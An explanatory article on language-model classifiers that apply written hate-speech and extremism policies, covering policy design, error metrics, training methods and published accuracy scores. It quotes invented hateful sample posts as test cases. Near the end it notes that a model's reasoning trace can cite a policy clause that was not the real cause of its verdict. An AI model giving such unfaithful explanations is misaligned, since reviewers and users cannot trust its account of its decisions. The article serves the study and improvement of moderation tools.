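# Policy-as-prompt safety classifiers for hate speech and violent extremist content

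## What policy-as-prompt classifiers do and what hate and extremism policies contain

Large online platforms receive more content than people could review, so they rely on software for much of their content moderation, the work of deciding which posts, comments, images and videos to carry. A policy-as-prompt classifier is a language model that takes a written policy and a piece of content as input and outputs whether the content violates the policy. Hate speech and violent extremist content (material that promotes, praises or supports violence for an ideological cause) are difficult to classify because policies differ between platforms, change over time, and make exceptions for people who repeat hateful words or name violent groups without endorsing them.

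### From labelled examples to written rules

Early automated filters searched for keywords or matched files against known forbidden ones, and users could evade them with small alterations. Machine learning then took over much of the work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the pipeline that became standard. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators label posts by them, and engineers train a model on the labelled posts until its outputs match the labels. The model then scores new posts.

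In this arrangement, the model never receives the written policy. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that developers curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples, and the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe ones have in common. It can learn the wrong rule without anyone noticing. For example, if annotators follow a rule that permits slurs inside quotations, but only a handful of the labelled posts contain a quotation, the classifier may well learn that any slur is a violation. Its input doesn't include the quotation rule that would correct this.

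Changing the rule is also slow. Engineers have to retrain the model, and the old labels still reflect the old rule. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling them is often impractical. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes how long labelling takes. Policy makers first label a few hundred posts to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to apply it, and the reviewers go on to produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from the first few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

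Language models offer a way round this, which Palla and colleagues named "policy-as-prompt". The platform puts its policy in the prompt, the text that a language model takes as input, and the model applies it directly. The platform changes a rule by editing the text. A custom policy is a set of rules that a platform or developer writes for its own use. The alternative is a fixed taxonomy, a list of harm categories that a model learned in training and applies by default. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) cites Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as models that work this way.

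OpenAI acknowledges that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model. The trained classifier is also faster and cheaper to run. Palla and colleagues observe that individual annotators' mistakes tend to average out across a large set of labels. A policy prompt lacks this protection, so whatever its author leaves out or phrases badly can directly affect the model's decisions.

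### From a policy to a verdict

Liu and colleagues frame the method as a classification problem. A single prompt, *q*, combines three texts: an instruction *I* that describes the task and the answer format, the policy *P*, and the content *C*.

*q* = [*I*; *P*; *C*]

The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Where the only answers are "violation" (*y* = 1) and "no violation" (*y* = 0), the number that matters is the violation probability:

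*p* = Pr(*y* = 1 | *q*)

The platform then chooses a threshold, *τ*, between 0 and 1, and flags the content if *p* ≥ *τ*. At a threshold of 0.8, it would flag a post with a violation probability of 0.85 but not one at 0.6. Engineers choose *τ* by trying values on a set of labelled posts until the balance between wrongly flagged posts and missed violations suits the platform. Whether a flag leads to removal, a warning or human review is a separate decision.

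*C* can include more than the post. Liu and colleagues' example prompt also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, any of which might help show whether a user is mocking a slur or using it.

Adjusting the threshold *τ* changes little when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by then, so the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. To get a smoother score, Liu and colleagues sample several lines of reasoning for the same post and combine the resulting probabilities.

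### How to count the errors

Four measures recur in research on these classifiers. They can be defined with an invented example in which a platform runs a classifier on 1,000 posts, 100 of which violate its policy.

| | Posts that violate the policy | Posts that the policy permits |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 | 40 |
| Classifier does not flag | 20 | 860 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 in this example. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the classifier flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

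Raising the threshold typically increases precision but lowers recall, since the classifier flags fewer posts and misses more violations. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are right, is 94% in this case, only four percentage points higher than the 90% that a classifier would score if it never flagged anything.

Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, runs on a platform where only 100 posts in 10,000 break the rules. It still catches 80 of them, but it wrongly flags 440 of the 9,900 permitted posts, so precision drops to 15%. Precision on a test set with a lot of hate speech is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to precision on a live platform where hate speech is rare.

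### The parts of a hate speech policy

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads is a useful example because it is long, public and full of the distinctions that a classifier has to apply.

A hate speech policy starts from protected characteristics, the traits it forbids attacking people for. Meta's list includes race, caste, religious affiliation, disability, sexual orientation, gender identity and serious disease. Age is protected only in combination with another protected characteristic. Meta protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe attacks, and it allows criticism of immigration policy. The policy protects people rather than ideas, so it forbids contempt for a religion's followers but allows contempt for its doctrines.

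Meta's policy then lists the forbidden acts in two tiers of severity. Tier 1 covers dehumanising comparisons (to insects, pathogens or "savages", for instance), allegations that a group are violent criminals or sexual predators, hopes that its members will die or fall ill, slurs, and stereotypes historically linked to violence, such as Holocaust denial. Tier 2 covers insults, expressions of disgust, targeted swearing and calls for exclusion. Each tier contains finer distinctions. For example, Meta forbids calls to keep women out of the labour market, which it treats as economic exclusion, but expressly allows arguments that women should not serve in the military. A model with only a general sense of sexism would have trouble predicting that distinction.

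Exception clauses permit otherwise forbidden content for particular purposes. Meta allows users to repeat someone else's hateful speech to condemn it or report on it. Repeating hateful speech to condemn it is a common form of counterspeech, which is speech that answers or condemns hate or extremism. Meta also allows some satire and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use about themselves with pride or familiarity. The exceptions for condemnation, reporting and reclaimed slurs require the speaker's intention to be clear, and Meta writes that "where intention is unclear, we may remove content".

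Some rules depend on facts outside the post. Meta, for example, prohibits some attacks on concepts and beliefs only when they are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination. To judge this, its reviewers consider whether an election or conflict is under way and whether the affected group has recently suffered violence. A classifier that receives only the policy and the post can't reliably determine either.

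OpenAI advises developers to build a policy prompt from four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and four to six short examples that fall just on either side of the boundary. It also advises them to avoid hedges such as "generally" and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early testing, its model did best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although it could give reasonable output with about 10,000. Meta's policy is roughly a thousand words long, so fitting it into the recommended range would mean condensing it, which could easily leave out exceptions.

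### Three ways to draw the line on extremism

A further difficulty with extremism policies is that their central term has no settled meaning. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, requires member companies to prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity in their policies, but it does not rely on a single definition of either. GIFCT's *Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* lists three sources that companies use: definitions, designation lists and behavioural indicators.

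**A general definition** sets out what makes an act or a group terrorist, and a moderator applies it to each case. It can cover a group that appeared last week, but someone has to choose which definition to use. GIFCT has collected 82 official definitions, 64 of terrorism and 18 of violent extremism, and it warns that countries disagree on the core elements.

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of terrorism either. *Defining Terrorism* (Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić, 2026) coded 470 definitions from academic, governmental and intergovernmental sources. Violence or force appears in 78.1% of them, a political aim in 70.0%, fear or terror in 51.5%, and civilian or non-combatant victims in only 25.5%. The wording also varies with purpose, as intimidation appears in 48.5% of the definitions that organisations use and 14.4% of the academic ones. The ranking of the main elements has barely changed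 since a 1988 study of 109 definitions. Lucić and colleagues conclude that the word's political and moral charge is a bigger obstacle than conceptual confusion. Governments have reasons to want a definition that covers some violence but excludes other violence, including their own.

The United Nations has not adopted a definition of terrorism. In early 2026 its Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, Ben Saul, proposed a narrow one (summarised in Tlhacoane, *Human Rights Council*, 2026). It requires a serious crime that intentionally causes death, serious injury or hostage-taking, together with a purpose of terrorising people or coercing a government, a political or ideological aim, and serious damage to a country or international organisation. Delegations broadly agreed that the world needs a precise definition, according to GICJ, a Geneva human rights organisation. The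 Pioneer's *'A terrorist is a terrorist'* (2026) reported that in July 2026 India was still urging member states to conclude a comprehensive convention on terrorism.

These differences change how the same case is classified. For example, a rebel group in a civil war might ambush soldiers but leave civilians alone. The definition that Lucić and colleagues derive from their data could cover the ambush because it does not require civilian victims. Saul's definition would exclude it as long as the rebels followed the laws of war. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* labels groups as terrorist only if they harm civilians or others outside the fighting. It would class the rebels as a "violent non-state actor", a category with lighter restrictions.

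**A designation list** names the organisations and people that the policy forbids users to promote. Lists give companies a legal basis for acting. After Canada listed the Proud Boys in 2021, platforms had firmer grounds to act against a group that might otherwise have counted as "awful but lawful", in the phrase of GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*. The same page also describes the drawbacks. Governments have listed journalists, activists and opposition parties, and most lists since 2001 have concentrated on Islamist groups. After the United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guard in 2019, Iran designated the US military in return, so a platform that followed every list would have to stop both Americans and Iranians from praising their own armed forces. National lists are also diverging. Phillips (2025), in *The end of US-led global counter-terrorism?*,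 describes the United States, whose list other countries had long tended to follow, turning its attention to drug traffickers and gangs.

Lists of designated people and groups are hard to use with policy-as-prompt classifiers. The Intercept (2023) reported that Meta's list is secret and covers thousands of people and groups. At a few tokens each, several thousand names would exceed even the 10,000 tokens that OpenAI describes as workable. If the prompt omits the names, the model must rely on what it learned in training about who is a terrorist, which may be out of date or reflect some other government's list. A separate lookup tool could supply the relevant entry, but the verdict would then depend on the lookup too.

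**A description of behaviour** defines a violation by what the post does. GIFCT runs a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a file another has already identified. In 2017 the database covered only images and videos from entities on a UN sanctions list. GIFCT widened it after the 2019 Christchurch attack, which the attacker livestreamed. It now also uses labels for behaviour: glorifying terrorist acts, recruitment and instruction, graphic violence connected with attacks, and imminent credible threats. Behavioural rules suit a classifier better than lists do, since more of the evidence is in the post. But GIFCT notes that a single post containing terrorist material may come from an activist, an academic or a news outlet.

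Meta combines all three. It uses a general definition and US government lists to help decide which groups to designate, and a description of behaviour to determine what users may not do for those groups. It forbids glorification (defending or celebrating the group's violence, or wishing to join), support (money, recruitment, passing on its messages) and representation (claiming to be a member). It allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but expects users to make their intent clear and removes ambiguous posts by default.

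Under Meta's policy, reposting a designated group's statement without comment counts as "support", but whether Meta removes the post depends on the group's tier. It removes the post if the group is a Tier 1 terrorist organisation. For the rebels in Tier 2, it removes only glorification, representation and material support, such as money or recruits, so the repost could stay up. To apply the policy correctly, a classifier needs the group's tier as well as the text of the post.

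### One post under two policies

In this invented post, the writer quotes a hateful remark to condemn it: "A man on my bus said Muslims are too stupid to vote. Disgraceful, and I told him so."

A learning site for children might have a strict civility policy: *no post may contain an insult about a religious or ethnic group, whether the writer endorses the insult, quotes it or reports it.* The post contains such an insult, so it violates this policy. A political forum might forbid only dehumanisation: *no post may compare people to animals, diseases or objects on the basis of a protected characteristic; all other speech about groups is permitted.* Calling people stupid is an insult but not a comparison of this kind, so the forum's policy permits the post. Both verdicts are correct because each follows from the policy applied. Anyone who objects that the civility policy silences a person who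 stood up to a bigot is criticising the policy, not the classifier that applied it.

Real companies have pairs of rules like this. Meta lets users quote a slur to condemn it, but the advertising version of its *Hateful Conduct* policy bars slurs in every context.

If the post instead quotes the man on the bus as saying Muslims are "vermin", its label under the civility policy stays the same. Its label under the dehumanisation policy becomes unclear, because that policy does not specify whether a quoted comparison counts. Two careful annotators could label the post differently, and a classifier whose label differed from either of theirs would not obviously be wrong. Adding an exception for quotations would resolve the ambiguity.

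The choice of policy can change a classifier's scores substantially. In the table of 1,000 posts, the labels might follow the dehumanisation policy, and 30 of the 40 wrongly flagged posts might quote an insult to condemn it. If those 30 were relabelled as violations under the civility policy and all other labels stayed the same, the classifier would have 110 correct flags, 10 wrong ones and 20 misses. Precision would rise from 67% to 92% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the classifier's verdicts were the same. A claim that a model detects hate speech with an F1 of 0.88 is therefore incomplete without the policy used to label the posts.

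The same pair of policies can also test whether a classifier follows the policy it is given. Every model has a trained prior, the judgement it tends to make about content when it receives no policy, and a model could score well on many test sets by following its prior and ignoring the policy. The post about the "stupid" remark would reveal this, because the two policies require different verdicts and a classifier that gives the same verdict under both is wrong under one of them.

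## How the models are trained to apply a written policy

Almost any current language model can take a policy in its prompt, but the policy may barely affect the answer if the model follows its trained prior instead. Developers have trained specialised models to apply written policies, and these models differ most in how many policies they were trained on.

Four model families cover the range of training methods: Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google, gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI, and CoPE from Zentropi, a company that makes content-labelling tools. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models, which are trained to label content as safe or unsafe, mainly in conversations between people and chatbots.

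### Llama Guard: editable categories, one taxonomy

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built Llama Guard from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its prompt has four parts: an instruction that specifies whose messages to judge, a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the answer format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the numbers of the violated categories on a second line. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first token serves as the probability of a violation.

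All the training labels followed one taxonomy of six unsafe categories. Violence and hate shared a category, which covered encouragement of violence as well as slurs, hateful sentiments and calls for discrimination. Meta's red team, specialists who look for harmful behaviour in models, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and about three quarters of these went into training.

Inan and colleagues altered the training examples in two ways so that the model would apply only the categories in its prompt. In some examples, they deleted a random number of categories that the content didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the content did violate and changed the label to "safe". A hateful message was therefore labelled "unsafe" if the prompt listed the hate category and "safe" if it didn't. They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't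 memorise them.

These alterations teach the model that the presence of a category matters, but not its wording, since the training never varied what "hate" meant. The training covered deleting the hate category. A platform that keeps the category but adds an exception for reclaimed slurs is relying on whatever general ability to follow instructions the model has kept from Llama 2.

Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard with changed categories on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled using its own taxonomy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation classifier.

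They conclude that changing the prompt is an effective way to adapt the model. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because supplying the right categories instead of the wrong ones raised the score by only 0.010. The two taxonomies presumably agree about most of the texts, so the test can't distinguish a model that applies new categories from one that largely ignores them. Scores also fell when the model had to pick out the specific OpenAI category. OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, but Llama Guard's training had merged them. Inan and colleagues found that the model did not tell them apart.

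Later versions kept the design and enlarged the taxonomy. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* has 14 categories, 13 of them from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and works in eight languages. To reduce false positives, Meta added harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse to the training data. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, from 2025, also takes images. Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and training the smaller model on safety labels. In August 2026, the documentation menu on the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page listed no version of Llama Guard later than 4.

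Hate now has its own category, for content that demeans or dehumanises people based on characteristics such as race, religion or caste. Violent extremism has no category of its own, and terrorism appears only as an example under "Violent Crimes", which covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. A platform that forbids praise of designated organisations would have to write its own category for this.

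Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how developers can customise the descriptions to suit their own uses. Nearly all the default descriptions begin "AI models should not create content", which fits a chatbot's output better than a user's post. Meta also cautions that any guard model is likely to do best on test data that follows the policy it was built on.

### ShieldGemma: one guideline and a yes-or-no score

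In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt contains the content, one safety guideline and a question about whether the content violates that guideline. The model must start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The hate speech guideline forbids content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on eight traits, including race, religion and caste.

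The score comes from comparing the probabilities of those two words. If LL(Yes) and LL(No) are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each, the violation probability is:

*p* = [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*] ÷ [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*]

Zeng and colleagues set *T* = 1 and *α* = 0 in their tests, which makes the violation probability equal to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2, and other words the remaining 0.2. The violation probability is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Raising *T* above 1 or *α* above 0 pulls it towards one half, making the classifier less confident. Setting *α* to 0.1 in this example would give 0.7.

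Each prompt covers one type of harm, so checking a post against a hate speech rule and a terrorism rule takes two runs. Zeng and colleagues use the highest score for the overall verdict. The policy author can replace the rule in a prompt and, because the output is a graded score, set a different threshold for each rule.

Most of the training data is synthetic. Zeng and colleagues generated 100,000 examples with Google's Gemini model, produced another 20,000 through criticism and rewriting, and added 14,000 from an Anthropic dataset. They then selected 15,000 examples across different topics, favouring cases about which an earlier Gemma model was uncertain. Three people labelled each example, and 10,500 were used for training. The labels covered six types of harm, each with one fixed definition. The definition of dangerous content includes "promotion of terrorism" as an example.

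To make ShieldGemma treat groups alike, Zeng and colleagues also took training examples that mentioned an identity, such as "Japanese", swapped in another from the same category, and kept the original label. This makes sense if the policy protects every nationality equally. But a hate speech policy might protect only listed groups, so the label should sometimes change with the group, and this training could make ShieldGemma less likely to change it.

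Zeng and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on the same 1,680 OpenAI texts, with OpenAI's definitions in the prompt, and it scored higher than Llama Guard. The model can therefore work with unfamiliar definitions, but they didn't run it with Google's own definitions for comparison, so it's unclear how much OpenAI's definitions contributed to the result.

*Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) explains that the newer ShieldGemma 2 is for images only. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page still listed no text versions other than the 2024 models. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 is "highly sensitive" to how the user words the safety principles and can give unpredictable results where the language is ambiguous. The policy text evidently affects the image model's output, though not always as its author intended.

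### gpt-oss-safeguard: a reward for matching experts

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both are reasoning models. They take a developer's policy and a piece of content, and write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI warns that the models only work properly with its "harmony" prompt format.

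The design has no built-in list of harms, so policy authors have wide freedom to choose what the model looks for. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a shopping site that wants to find fake reviews. A prompt can also contain several policies. OpenAI tested this internally and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy in the prompt.

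The model is an open version of an approach that OpenAI developed for its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning. During training, Safety Reasoner receives a policy and an item, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. If the verdict matches a human expert's judgement, it receives a reward, and training makes similar reasoning more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write example reasoning for each case.

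OpenAI reports that this taught the model to reason about how a policy leads to a judgement. In principle, though, rewarding the model for matching experts doesn't force it to use the policy. If the training policies mostly forbid content the model would flag anyway, it can earn most of the reward from its trained prior. This risk depends largely on how often two training policies require different verdicts on the same content, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give this figure. Zentropi built CoPE's training around such conflicts between policies.

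### CoPE: the same posts under contradictory policies

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on triplets of a policy, a post and a label. In what they call contradictory example training, the same post appears with several policies and gets different labels. Each label is correct under the policy it is paired with, so labels for the same post contradict each other only across policies.

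The training covers hate speech, violent threats, harassment, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and drug sales. For each subject, the team first wrote a moderately strict seed policy. Such policies tend to contain many prohibitions and exceptions, which gives the team plenty to vary. Every policy has the same layout: a definition of the subject, lists of violations and exceptions, and some borderline examples.

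The team then wrote four more versions of each seed policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. They loosened a policy by removing or narrowing prohibitions and adding or widening exceptions, and tightened it by doing the reverse. The table below shows how this might work for three invented posts. A 1 means the post violates the policy.

| Version of the policy | "Germans are vermin." | "Germans have no sense of humour." | "My uncle called Germans vermin. Shameful." |
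|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: forbids only calls for violence against a nationality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looser: also forbids comparing a nationality to animals, except in quotations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed: also forbids calling a nationality stupid or dirty, except in quotations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter: also forbids any negative generalisation about a nationality, except in quotations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strictest: the same, with no exception for quotations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

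A model that ignored the policy would have to give each post the same label every time. Its best labels for the three posts would be 1, 0 and 0, which are right in 4, 3 and 4 of the five rows. It could therefore get at most 11 of the 15 labels right, or 73%, however well it recognizes hateful content. It can do better only by using the policy text, so contradictory labels should stop a model from relying on its trained prior.

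A model could still get all 15 labels right without working out what any clause means. The labels in each column change only once, from 0 to 1, as the policy gets stricter, so the model could estimate how severe the post is and how strict the policy sounds, then compare the two.

Smaller changes to the definitions make this shortcut less useful. For some subjects, the team made three to five variants of each of the five policies by deleting a subcategory or a definition, such as two of the protected groups. They left the other wording unchanged, so a small textual difference determined the label. If the seed policy also protected women, for example, deleting nationality would change the label of "Germans are vermin" to 0 but leave "Women are vermin" at 1, which a model could not predict from an estimate of overall strictness. One seed policy then yields about 15 to 25 policies, each with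 its own labels for the same posts.

Chakrabarti and colleagues write that the method eliminates the model's ability to rely on cultural shortcuts. This is probably too strong, because only posts on which the policies disagree require the model to use the policy. If every version permits a post, or every version forbids it, the model can label it correctly from its prior alone. Chakrabarti and colleagues also expect the model to handle any policy that falls between the extremes in its training. This seems reasonable for a hate speech policy of intermediate strictness. But the seven subjects don't include violent extremism, and a rule against praising designated groups doesn't fall between two rules about violent threats.

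### Labelling by paraphrase

Labelling every post in a training set separately for each policy would take human annotators a very long time, so Chakrabarti and colleagues used AI to produce most of the labels. Their procedure, which they call binocular labelling, also finds ambiguities in the policies.

1. The team writes a policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning. The team lightly corrects the result.
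3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a collection of posts under the paraphrase, then labels the same posts again under the original.
4. The team sets aside the posts whose two labels agree. They read the others and keep whichever label is more faithful to the original policy.
5. They revise the policy to remove the ambiguities that the mismatches exposed, and start again from step 2.

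The cycle stops when the two sets of labels agree at an F1 above 0.9. F1 here treats one set as the truth and measures the other against it, and swapping the two gives the same result. For example, if SafetyKit flags 100 posts under each wording and 85 are the same, F1 is 0.85 and the policy needs more work. If 92 are the same, F1 is 0.92 and the cycle can stop. The team then makes a last round of manual corrections, again concentrating on discrepancies.

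The team used the paraphrase as the final text for each of the four stricter and looser versions. The versions therefore differed in wording as well as substance, so the model couldn't learn to associate a verdict with a stock phrase.

The test is based on the idea that a clear policy should lead to the same labels however it is phrased. If rewording the policy changes a label, the text was probably unclear. But labels could also match because SafetyKit followed GPT-4's trained prior under both wordings, even where both labels were wrong. Sending only the mismatches to human reviewers would tend to miss these errors, and CoPE would then learn them as correct readings of the policy.

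Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that lets readers reach the same label without conferring. The paraphrase test only approximates this, because it compares one AI tool with itself.

### What unambiguous policies leave out

Training on contradictory labels only works if each policy gives a definite answer. Given a vague rule against "offensive content about protected groups", a model could use its general sense of what is offensive and still match most labels. The team therefore left out criteria that depend on the truth of a claim, the author's intentions, or information outside the policy. They also limited the training to English text and yes-or-no verdicts.

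These are large omissions for hate speech and extremism policies, which often depend on the speaker's intention or on a list of designated groups. CoPE can take such policies as input, but its training did not cover applying those parts.

Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that highly subjective categories may not reach the required level of agreement. They suggest that this requirement may even be useful, because it forces policy authors to state their criteria instead of assuming that everyone shares them. They also point out that large platforms already write exacting rules for frontline reviewers and mostly don't let them use discretion. This fairly describes much routine moderation, but these rules often tell reviewers to pass difficult cases to someone with more context. A model that can only answer 0 or 1 can't do that, although a platform could send posts that score near the threshold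 to a person.

Zentropi released *CoPE-B-A4B*, the second version, in May 2026. It uses a newer base model, Gemma 4, and a four-pass process of AI-assisted relabelling. The prompt consists of a short instruction to answer "1" if the content meets the criteria and "0" if not, followed by the policy and then the content. Policy and content together can now run to 256,000 tokens, up from about 8,000, so the length of a policy like Meta's is no longer an obstacle. Zentropi warns that a policy with several labels will not work, so a platform has to split it and run the model once for each part.

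Users can change a rule without retraining the model, but moving to the new version takes some work. CoPE-B is more confident on average, so thresholds that suited the first version no longer apply, and Zentropi advises users to revise policies they tuned for the old model.

### Reasoning or a single token

CoPE outputs its label in one token, and platforms can use Llama Guard and ShieldGemma similarly by reading the probability of the first token. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a label. This difference affects speed, cost and what a policy author can learn from the model's mistakes.

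A language model makes a pass through its network for each token it generates. A single-token model stops after the first, while a reasoning model may generate thousands for each decision, according to Zentropi. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and CoPE-B use similar numbers of parameters per token (3.6 billion and 3.8 billion), so for the same policy and post, most of the difference in computation comes from gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning. A platform that classified 10 million posts a day would generate 10 million tokens with a single-token model and 5 billion with a reasoning model that averaged 500 tokens per post.

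Chakrabarti and colleagues say a classifier must respond within 100 milliseconds for a platform to check a post before other users see it. They report a time of under 200 milliseconds for the first CoPE model, so even a single-token model may not always meet that limit.

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard would be hard to run on all of a platform's content. In some recent product launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power. OpenAI reduces the burden by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner examines, and by sometimes running Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues. The first measure can prevent a custom policy from being fully enforced. If a fast classifier detects only severe hate, it won't pass on the mild insults that a strict civility policy forbids, and the reasoning model will never evaluate them.

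In return, the policy author gets an explanation. If the reasoning shows that the model treated a quotation as the user's own opinion, the author can add a clause about quotations. With a single-token model, the author has to work this out from a pattern of errors. CoPE gives no explanations, and Chakrabarti and colleagues list them as future work.

The explanation isn't always reliable. Because a reasoning trace is generated text, it may include an exception that isn't in the policy or a remark the user never made. It may also give a plausible reason that isn't the real cause of the verdict, since a model might reach its answer from its trained prior and then cite a clause that fits. Training that rewards only the verdict does little to prevent this. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff, not general users. A platform that has to tell someone why it removed their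 post should therefore check the trace against the policy and the post before passing on any of it.

Some newer models combine the approaches. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), a guard model for text and images, adds support for both custom policies and reasoning.

### Which models count as policy-as-prompt

Sources disagree about whether Llama Guard and ShieldGemma belong in this category. Inan and colleagues present swapping in other taxonomies as one of Llama Guard's main features, and Meta still documents how to do it, but OpenAI's user guide and Zentropi treat both as fixed-taxonomy models. Google's own descriptions of ShieldGemma differ. Google DeepMind writes that it judges content against "pre-defined safety policies", while the model card refers to principles that the user provides.

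Chakrabarti and colleagues surveyed eleven moderation models and sorted them by how far each can adapt to a new policy. The table shows how they classified five of these models, and adds CoPE for comparison.

| Model | What the policy author can supply | Output | Classification by Chakrabarti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Category names, descriptions and examples | "Safe" or "unsafe", with violated categories | Promptable, with or without examples |
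| ShieldGemma | One guideline per run | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Pre-defined policies |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | One or more complete policies | Reasoning and a conclusion | Policy-as-prompt |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | A description of a risk | Label and confidence score | Policy-as-prompt |
| STAND-Guard | A policy | Yes-or-no label | Policy-as-prompt |
| CoPE-B | One policy with a yes-or-no answer | 0 or 1 | Not in the survey; trained on contradictory policies |

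The boundaries can also change as developers update their models. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) report in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* that IBM recently improved Granite Guardian so that users can describe their own risks in the prompt without training the model further.

The disagreement over whether Llama Guard and ShieldGemma count as policy-as-prompt classifiers comes from two different criteria. The first is what the prompt accepts, and both models qualify because they take a written rule and a piece of content and return a verdict. The second is what the developers trained the model to do. Both models learned from one set of definitions, so they had little or no practice applying custom rules. Zentropi argues that, as a result, they tend to flag too much or to miss criteria that their own taxonomy lacks.

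For a platform, how a model was trained is more informative than whether its prompt accepts a custom policy, because a model can accept a policy without following it. But training is only a guide to a model's likely behavior. A large enough general model might follow a new definition without special training, and a model trained on many policies might still fall back on its prior when a rule is unusual.

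## Accuracy on labelled hate speech and violence tests

The usual test of how accurately a model applies a policy is to run it on posts that people have labelled under that policy. Most public hate speech datasets don't suit this test because their labels follow some general definition of hate rather than a platform's rules. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fix this. The team used 28 annotators and a GPT model to assemble hateful and non-hateful examples for each of Facebook's 41 hate speech policies. The leading detectors of the time often failed to conform to the policies. Adding the new examples to one popular detector's training data made it conform better, and it scored about as well as before on its original test.

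Published tests suggest that policy-as-prompt classifiers still make many mistakes, and the scores vary a great deal with the test.

### OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), released with the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October, compares them with the general gpt-oss models they came from, the internal Safety Reasoner, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

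| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI's internal test measures multi-policy accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy in the prompt. The scores can therefore be much lower than the model's accuracy on each policy. For example, if a prompt contains ten policies and a model is right 93% of the time on each, with independent errors, it would get all ten labels right on only about 48% of texts (0.93¹⁰).

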